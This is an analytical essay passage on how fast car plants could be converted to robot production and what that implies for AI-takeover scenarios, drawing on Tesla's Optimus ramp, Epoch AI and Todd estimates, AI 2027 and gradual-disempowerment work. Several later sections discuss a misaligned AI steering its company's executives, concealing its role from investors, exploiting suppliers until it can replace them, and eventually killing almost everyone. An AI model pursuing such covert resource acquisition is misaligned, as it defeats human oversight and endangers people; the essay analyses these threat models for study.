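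Tesla kept the building and scrapped or moved the line. It moved workers and engineers from the old models to the robot programme, along with dozens from the Model Y. This fits the evidence from the aerospace closures, where skilled workers were easier to redeploy than specialised machines.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (July 2026) described the robot lines as still being installed. On 21 October the company announced that production had started. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and Musk said that reaching this rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

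Tesla does not publish how many robots it makes. It left the capacity entry for Optimus blank in its third-quarter results (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The best available figures come from The Information (cited in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in small test batches in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, the August rate was about 2% of what the line is meant to produce.

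Tesla keeps most of these robots in-house for testing, training and data collection. A few work in supervised areas of its factories, on tasks that engineers have programmed in advance. They are not yet the version Tesla intends to sell.

The hands are the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to make. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and that the custom gears are not yet reliable. Suppliers have had trouble maintaining quality at higher volumes. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how many robots Tesla can finish.

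Musk had warned investors on the July earnings call that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain" (Tesla (2026)). When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them. For Optimus, it has had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself, and Musk expected the early growth in output to be "quite flat and long". A carmaker's network of suppliers is a large part of its value, but much of Ford's network would not help a buyer make robots.

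Some of the delay at Fremont comes from the AI rather than from manufacturing. Tesla's AI can't yet handle general tasks, so the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots solely for training. Building them would take 20 to 40 weeks at 500 a week. A superintelligence might not need them. It might also design a better hand, but someone would still have to run the hand for months to find out whether it wears out.

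Musk now says Tesla could reach large-scale production of its Optimus robot around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla is building a new factory in Texas for its second generation of robot lines, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. Although Tesla has the most experience of converting a car line to make robots, it plans to put most of its robot capacity in the new factory.

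### How long a conversion takes

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI collected construction and retooling times in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). The table adds the plants described above.

| Project | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | 8 months | new plant, groundbreaking to trial cars |
| Typical new plant in China | 10–12 months | construction |
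| Typical new plant in the West | 2 years or more | construction |
| Ford, Louisville | 8–10 months | petrol cars to electric ones |
| Tesla, Fremont | over 5 months | last car to announced start of robot production |
| Lordstown | a year or more | sale to SoftBank; still retooling in August 2026 |
| Willow Run | 35 months | start of construction to one bomber an hour |

An existing plant can therefore save an American company a year or more. In China, where builders can finish a new factory in as little as six to nine months, it saves little or nothing. But the figures for Louisville and Fremont stop at or before the first products. If Musk is right about the year that follows, Fremont will have taken about a year and a half to reach full output, still half the time Willow Run took.

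### A billion robots, by weight

Alexander refers readers to Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* for an estimate of how many robots all this could produce. Todd, who co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, assumes that robots have become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, and asks how fast factories could supply them.

Todd starts with the cost of humanoid robots, which was about $100,000 each when he wrote. Companies then made perhaps 10,000 a year. In many industries, each doubling of production lowers costs by about 20%. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would lower the cost to about $10,000 (0.8¹⁰ of the original). A robot at that price that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. Todd thinks people would then want about a billion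 robots a year.

He estimates how many robots could be made from the weight of the world's car production. Manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. He assumes that half of this capacity, 67.5 billion kilograms, would carry over to robots. At about 80 kilograms per robot, that is enough for 844 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the change could take less than five years, since carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

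Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks people who know manufacturing to correct it. He notes that a single part, such as a sensor, could be the bottleneck. In his much slower alternative, robot makers cannot use car factories and instead double their output every year from 10,000, taking 17 years to reach a billion.

In a comment under the essay, one reader argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because they depend on several layers of suppliers, and that robots need far more precise parts than cars. The reader estimated that scaling up would take 20 years. Tesla's experience supports the first two points, but the estimate looks too pessimistic now that Tesla makes hundreds of robots a week, even if few of them are useful yet.

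### Half a million robots, by parts

Denain and Rivière ask what a robot maker would run out of first. They estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

Floor space is not the main problem. Agility Robotics, an American company, has a 70,000-square-foot robot factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of this target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the roughly 0.1 cars per square foot that car plants make. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. This is a large undertaking,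 but the world's car industry is several times bigger.

The parts are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid needs.

| Component | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
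| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Factories make about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year, and the robot in the study uses six of these, which gives the limit of 500,000 robots a year. The true limit is lower because other industries also need these reducers. Hands as complicated as those on Tesla's Optimus could triple the number each robot needs, though simpler hands may be good enough for warehouse work.

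One plant the size of Lordstown could build more humanoids than the world's present supply of reducers would allow. At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, its 6.2 million square feet could produce about 560,000. A buyer who acquired all of Ford's plants would have plenty of space but not enough reducers for the robots' joints.

The limit should rise, since reducers are easier to make than computer chips. They need no clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding quickly and accepting lower margins than their Japanese competitors. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, demand surges, and companies spend much of 2028 building capacity. In that scenario, Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually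 good luck.

The study's second method uses past emergencies. In the most comparable cases, including wartime tanks and fighter planes, the annual growth factor of production was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. If the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and output is doubling every nine months, production is growing about 2.5-fold a year. An emergency would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be roughly 9 to 34 million a year, which the study gives as 10–30 million. The count of parts and factories gives a lower figure because new reducer plants also take time to build.

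### Where the two estimates part

Todd's figure is about 280 times the top of Epoch AI's "clearly achievable" range. Some of the gap comes from how many robots a plant could build in place of each car. Todd compares them by weight and gets more than nine, while Denain and Rivière compare them by floor space and get slightly less than one. If every car plant in the world switched to humanoids at Denain and Rivière's rate, output would be about 81 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure, even with unlimited parts.

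Tesla's Fremont plant could help settle this. Tesla plans to make a million robots a year in the space where it could make 100,000 cars. That ratio of ten to one is very close to Todd's. At 300 to 500 robots a week, the line would make only 16,000 to 26,000 a year, so it had not yet matched its old capacity of 100,000 cars. If Tesla gets near its design rate in 2028, Denain and Rivière's estimate of floor space will look far too cautious.

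Parts account for more of the gap. Weight is a poor measure of what a car industry could make, because most of a car's weight is in metal panels, glass, seats and tyres, and the presses that shape its doors can't cut precise gears. Todd's 844 million robots, with six planetary reducers each, would require about 5 billion reducers a year, roughly 1,700 times current production.

Carmakers do have some relevant machines. Automatic transmissions contain planetary gears, so Ford's transmission plants might be more useful for making robots than its assembly lines. But the gears in a robot's joints must have much less play, or its hand will miss what it reaches for. Neither Todd nor Epoch AI estimates how much of this equipment could be converted to robot production.

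The two estimates also cover different periods, up to five years for Todd's and only three for Epoch AI's scenario. If output kept growing at the emergency rates for another two years after those three, 3 million robots would become about 37 million at the slower rate, and 10 million would become about 300 million at the faster one. Nobody has shown that production could keep growing that fast from such a high level. But the disagreement is more about how many years it would take to make hundreds of millions of robots than about whether the world could eventually do it.

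Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. Their figures are therefore a forecast without Alexander's superintelligence and can't refute his forecast. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. AI 2027's one-year version of Willow Run requires a threefold speedup, which is within that range, but Todd offers no evidence for the range.

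A superintelligence could plausibly have avoided some of Willow Run's delays by designing the tools correctly the first time, planning around changes to the bomber, and teaching new workers faster. It would still have had to wait for machine tools to arrive and for houses to be built near the plant. With robots, the equivalent wait would be for reducers and the machines that make them.

For that reason, Ford is an odd first purchase for an AI developer that wants robots soon. Reducer makers are much smaller companies. A developer could pay several of them in advance to expand, and rent or convert a closed car plant while it waited. Many of the best suppliers are in Japan and China, whose governments would have a say in any attempt to buy these companies outright.

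## What the cases mean for scenarios in which an AI gains resources by trade

Alexander's remark about Ford is part of a longer scenario for how AI might come to run physical industry, and other researchers have described versions in which nobody buys a carmaker. Nearly all of these rely on trade at some point, because an AI in a data centre has to get its first machines from people. But ordering parts or hiring workers is much easier than buying a company, and most of the problems in the cases so far came from buying companies.

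### The car factories in AI 2027

The purchase Alexander has in mind appears in only one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control of the AI. By February 2028 a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, can design robots much faster than anyone can build them. American plants make about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* supposes that a buyer who converted 10% of the plants might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and could pay with "a fraction of a percent" of its equity. That estimate is right even for buying all of Ford at $63.2 billion, which would take 0.6% of OpenBrain's equity.

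The same passage gives two other reasons to expect success: factory owners foresee huge profits and compete to work with OpenBrain, and the government supports it. If both are true, OpenBrain may not need to own the factories.

The plan is to make a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids. If converted car plants made one robot for every car they make now, that would take the entire American car industry. AI 2027 assumes that a robot economy would double roughly every year. If robots built more robots at that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than three years, and OpenBrain has about five months. Nearly all the growth would therefore have to come from converting other existing plants. OpenBrain could afford to buy them, but antitrust law would be an obstacle after it bought the first carmaker, so it would probably have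 to contract with most of the owners instead.

The scenario acknowledges that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines as fast as it describes. It describes superintelligences on the phone to every worker and supplier at once. It also cites, with "a massive grain of salt", a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time.

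In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 has effectively taken over OpenBrain. The United States and China create special economic zones, where they waive most regulation and an AI plans production. Wall Street invests trillions, though the story doesn't mention anyone buying car plants. People who have lost their jobs come for high pay and shares, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. Trade with the human economy lets them grow faster than they could alone. Agent-5's successor keeps expanding with official permission until 2030, when it kills almost everyone.

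Removing rules in a zone doesn't supply it with machines. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that small zones could cover a few blocks of Detroit. Ford would still own any plant it had on those blocks.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production could grow much faster once AI can do people's thinking for them. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms.

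Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume workers could become twice as productive if AI brought the average worker close to the level of the best. Better management could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three factors gives 12, which they round to 10.

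Some of these gains probably overlap, because top firms also hire better workers and own better machines. Extra workers also need equipment. In a standard production function with a fixed stock of machines, output rises with labour to the power of about 0.6, roughly labour's share of American income. Four times as much effective labour would then raise output only 2.3-fold (4⁰·⁶). If better management tripled that, output would rise about sevenfold. A robot factory that was short of reducers would gain less.

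Most of the tenfold gain depends on people accepting direction from the AI. An owner who wants the gain can hire the AI, so nobody has to buy the firm. Buying the firm would help only where the current owners or managers refuse, and those managers might also resist a new owner.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year for the robot stage. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its buildings and machines were worth. If it made nothing but more buildings and machines, it could double them in about two years, and AI management might shorten that. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but at that pace the robots would also need new factories within weeks. Allowing for construction raises the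 estimate to about a year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from American input-output tables, official statistics on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

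Machinery accumulates much faster when more of its output is reinvested. Suppose machinery worth 100 produces 80 a year, and 10 of it wears out each year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, 16 is left to reinvest. After replacing the worn-out machinery, the stock grows by 6% a year and doubles in 12 years. If they consume nothing, it grows by 70% a year and doubles in 16 months. Today's economy has little reason to reinvest everything because it would have nobody to work the extra machines.

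Binder's yearly doubling begins only once robots already run the economy. Reaching that point would take several years, partly because machine tools are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, the prices of physical goods rise, and idle factories start up again.

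That boom would help an AI developer raise money, but it would also make factories more expensive, just as demand for AI raised the price of Core Scientific's data centres. A developer that waited until its robots worked would be bidding for factories against everyone else who knew the robots worked.

### Losing influence without selling anything

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy without any AI plotting to take it. Companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers would do better than those that insisted on human approval, so competition would push the rest to follow. Wages would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that now steers most production. People might stay rich through shares or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy makes. In a worse version, AI-run businesses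 outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

An AI could gain control of physical industry without any factory being sold. Ford's managers could approve whatever their AI recommended while its shareholders kept their shares, and a merger agency would have no merger to review. Specialised machines would also be less of a problem, because a company that replaces a tenth of its equipment each year can change a whole plant in ten years without scrapping anything early.

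The Mannesmann takeover supports part of this argument. Most of Mannesmann's owners were indifferent to who ran the company, and owners like them would probably accept AI management that raised profits. They could still vote to reverse it later. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fear of falling behind competitors would discourage owners from doing this. A law that bound all the competitors at once should therefore make reversal easier. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption.

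### Who could own, sign and vote

Whether an AI could buy Ford depends on its legal position. The table compares an AI developer whose leaders direct its AI, a developer where a misaligned AI makes the decisions in practice, and an AI with no company behind it.

| | Leaders direct the AI | Misaligned AI decides in practice | AI with no company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the factory | the company | the company | the AI cannot |
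| Who signs | human officers | human officers, on the AI's advice | nobody with legal authority |
| Who votes | shareholders and human directors | the same people | the AI has no vote |
| Seller | may refuse or want more | the same, and may sue over what the offer hid | has no legal buyer to deal with |
| State | merger review and politics | the same, with more reason to step in if it learns of the AI's role | would have to grant legal status first |
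| Organisation | managers and workers may resist | the same, and the company's leaders may stop approving | cannot appoint managers |
| New use | unsuitable machines, missing parts | the same | the same |

A developer whose leaders direct its AI is an ordinary buyer. The AI might work out before the bid which of Ford's machines suit robots, but however good its analysis, the Ford family would keep its special votes and the union would keep its contract.

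A company's paperwork would look the same whether its executives or a misaligned AI made the decisions. Aghion and Tirole's formula for a subordinate's real authority shows that the executives might keep formal control but decide little. If the AI understands 99% of the choices and the executives understand 5%, the AI in effect makes (1 − 0.05) × 0.99, or 94%, of them. In the race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always give it.

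The AI's power in that position lasts only as long as people with formal control keep approving its proposals. At Nexperia, a court suspended the chief executive and moved the owner's votes to an administrator within a week. Paying in shares would add a legal risk, because American investors can sue if the registration document for new shares leaves out something important, such as who really runs the company.

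An AI with no company can't buy Ford under present law. Most legal systems recognise human beings and juridical persons such as companies, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), and an AI is neither. When software places a binding order, the order binds the person or company the software acts for. Delaware, where Ford is incorporated, also requires a company's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

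A legislature could change this. *From Slaves to Synths?* says there is little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and adds that other states would probably recognise it. Companies have also gained rights over time. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2010 US Supreme Court ruling that applied freedom of speech to corporations and a 2014 ruling that applied religious freedom to privately held ones.

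Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and its owners' identities would be on record. The aim is to give courts something to punish. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should deter it, at least while it expects courts to keep enforcing their judgments.

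An A-corp could bid for a factory, but it would face the same obstacles as any other company and would start without OpenAI's valuation. If it began with $10 million and doubled its wealth every year, it would need more than 12 years to afford Ford. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AIs might "effectively own themselves", but an A-corp would still have human owners.

### Cooperation instead of ownership

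A superintelligence might not care who owned Ford. If it designed a robot that would make Ford's owners rich, they would probably agree to build the robot, much as AMD and Oracle have expanded to serve OpenAI. AI 2027 describes a superintelligence, Agent-5, that gets its way mostly by being useful and giving good advice. It argues that the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

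The largest transfer of assets between companies in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 happens through the government and has little to do with OpenBrain's valuation. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to close the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 explains that the transfer works because the five companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for places in the merged project.

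Governments would have a reason to help. Alexander compares an economy that automates fully and grows by 50% a year with one that automates half-heartedly and grows by 25%. If the two started at the same size, the first would be two and a half times as large after five years. A government that believed those figures would be reluctant to let a merger review delay a conversion.

But a government that helps can ask for something in return, as the U.S. Steel agreement shows, and voters may want their jobs protected. In the slowdown ending, the public mostly wants AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%. The government in the scenario still presses ahead because it fears China. A real government might do the same, or it might allow the robots but forbid plants from dismissing workers.

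If a company's owners are willing to sign a contract, they don't have to sell the company, and most merger law doesn't apply. Contracting is therefore a good answer to the objection that OpenAI can't buy Ford. The answer is weaker for a production line built around one developer's robot, because Ford would want payment in advance or a guarantee. Ford could also back out before the contract was binding, as Nvidia did from its planned investment in OpenAI.

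A misaligned AI might not need its suppliers to cooperate for long. In the race ending, Agent-5 and its successor need people's labour for about two years. A contract too fragile for a company planning to make robots for decades could be good enough for an AI that expected to replace its suppliers.

### A higher valuation

OpenAI's shares would probably rise if it showed that its AI could run a factory better than anyone else. A $10 trillion company could buy Ford with $126 billion of its own shares, twice Ford's price including the takeover premium, and its shareholders would give up only 1.2% of the company. Even if robot makers and their suppliers became ten times as expensive, an AI developer that size could buy several of them.

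A valuation like that would depend on investors believing they would receive the profits. They would need courts that enforced their rights, managers who respected those rights, and a government that didn't take most of the money. If investors thought there was a 40% chance of getting nothing, the shares should be worth about 40% less than if investors were sure of receiving the profits.

A misaligned AI would have particular trouble paying in shares, because its company's shares keep their value only while investors believe that people control the AI. If the AI's role became known halfway through a takeover, the shares would probably collapse and the seller would withdraw. An AI company with plenty of cash would be less exposed, because a seller who has been paid in cash doesn't need to trust the buyer afterwards.

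### Visible purchases and long waits

Large purchases are also hard to hide. A buyer whose stake in a listed American company passes 5% has to disclose it within days, and a bidder for Ford would also have to notify the agencies that review mergers. An order for several years' output of reducers would be less public, but the few companies that make them would notice.

Visibility helps only if somebody objects to what they see. In the race ending, robot factories fill the zones in plain sight, and most people take them as good news. Regulators with no reason for suspicion would be assessing what looked like a popular and profitable company.

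Building physical industry takes time, which gives people longer to change their minds. Binder's build-up and the humanoid build-up that Denain and Rivière forecast both take years, while AI 2027 allows only months. A developer could try to shorten the wait by paying for new reducer plants early, but it would have to do so before it knew how many robots it could sell.

### Robots instead of workers

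Robots would eventually remove the need for Ford's workforce. The journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-testing organisation METR, disagree about how long that would take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss when AI and its machines could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20.

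Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots mostly lack good enough brains, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee is more worried about hands, repairs and cost. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't much use, even if it can do a person's job when it works. Lee gives the example of Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't, although the company has grown a lot.

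Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories with only the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of that work because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

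An AI might need only some human workers. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could do the remaining jobs in a largely automated economy. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs are in scattered places, such as a mine in Chile. Lee also hopes people wouldn't put up with wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. A unionised company like Ford would normally have to bargain with the union before introducing cameras.

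Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But each of those workers would have more power to stop production, like the strikers at General Motors' parts plants in 1998. To be safe from strikes, an AI would have to automate the last few jobs, which may be the hardest.

### Whether property rights would last

All of this assumes that someone, usually the state, could and would still enforce ownership of shares and factories. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property before, and that past states still needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would have less reason to respect anyone's property claims. Binder compares such governments to those that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

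An AI more powerful than the state would have even less reason to respect people's property. If it could take a factory without paying, owning shares in the factory wouldn't protect people. AIs might still respect one another's property to avoid costly fights, but an agreement between them wouldn't have to include people. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs divide the resources of space and rely on a jointly designed AI to enforce the deal.

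Property would plausibly last if people kept control. The people directing the AIs would mostly be property owners. An AI trained to obey the law and its developer's instructions would uphold existing contracts unless someone changed the rules. Any change would have to get past investors and officials with a lot to lose. In the slowdown ending, wealth survives and people with the right AI investments become trillionaires, but they rank below the few people who control the AIs.

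The outcome therefore depends on who can enforce a claim after the change, and whether those enforcers still gain from honouring it. An AI that needs Ford's suppliers next year has a reason to pay them this year. Once it can replace them, it no longer has that reason, and only its own values or a stronger enforcer would protect the suppliers.

For a Ford shareholder deciding whether to accept OpenAI shares in exchange, the risk that all property becomes worthless matters less than it seems, because it would wipe out the Ford shares too. A risk that affects only AI companies matters much more. Suppose a Ford share will be worth $100 if property rights last, the OpenAI shares offered for it will be worth $130, and there is a 20% chance that all property becomes worthless. On average, the Ford share is worth $80 and the OpenAI shares are worth $104. If there is also a further 20% chance that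 the government takes over AI companies without compensation but leaves carmakers alone, the Ford share is still worth $80, but the OpenAI shares are worth only $78.

That second risk is plausible. In the later years of AI 2027's slowdown ending, almost all government revenue comes from taxing AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them, so a seller who believed the scenario might want to be paid in cash.

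### Where a scenario needs a purchase

Every scenario here includes ordinary buying and selling of parts, power or labour. Far fewer depend on buying a company that owns factories.

| Scenario | Where buying factories would matter | How it could go ahead without that |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | the first car plants, in February 2028 | contracts with willing owners and government backing |
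| AI 2027, race ending | possibly the earliest plants, before the zones are running | investors' money, hired workers and official permission |
| Forethought, AI-directed labour | firms whose managers refuse AI direction | owners hire the AI themselves |
| Forethought and Binder, robot factories | suppliers of scarce parts and machine tools | advance payments, and new plants wherever the law allows |
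| Gradual disempowerment | nowhere | owners hand over decisions and keep their shares |

OpenAI's valuation helps most in the slowdown ending, where the developer needs existing plants within months. Even there, the developer could pay owners to convert their plants instead of taking over their companies. In the gradual scenario, Ford's owners could lose control of Ford's decisions even if no AI company were worth much, though a high valuation might speed up that loss by giving AI companies more to spend on computing and lobbying.

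Binder doubts that regulation could prevent a build-up for long, because a place that allowed it would grow rich and others would follow. This argument is more convincing for new factories than for existing ones. A developer can put a new plant in another state or country, but it can't move Ford's Michigan plants there, or the people who know how to run them. The United States therefore has the most influence early on, while a developer still needs plants that are already running.

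A government with enough power over its own industry could direct it without buying it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in the industrial stage and could win it even after losing the race to build the most capable AI. One plausible reason is that such a state could order a carmaker to convert, while an American developer would have to persuade the carmaker's owners. An order wouldn't make the machines more suitable or produce the missing reducers, though China's reducer makers and fast builders would shorten the wait.
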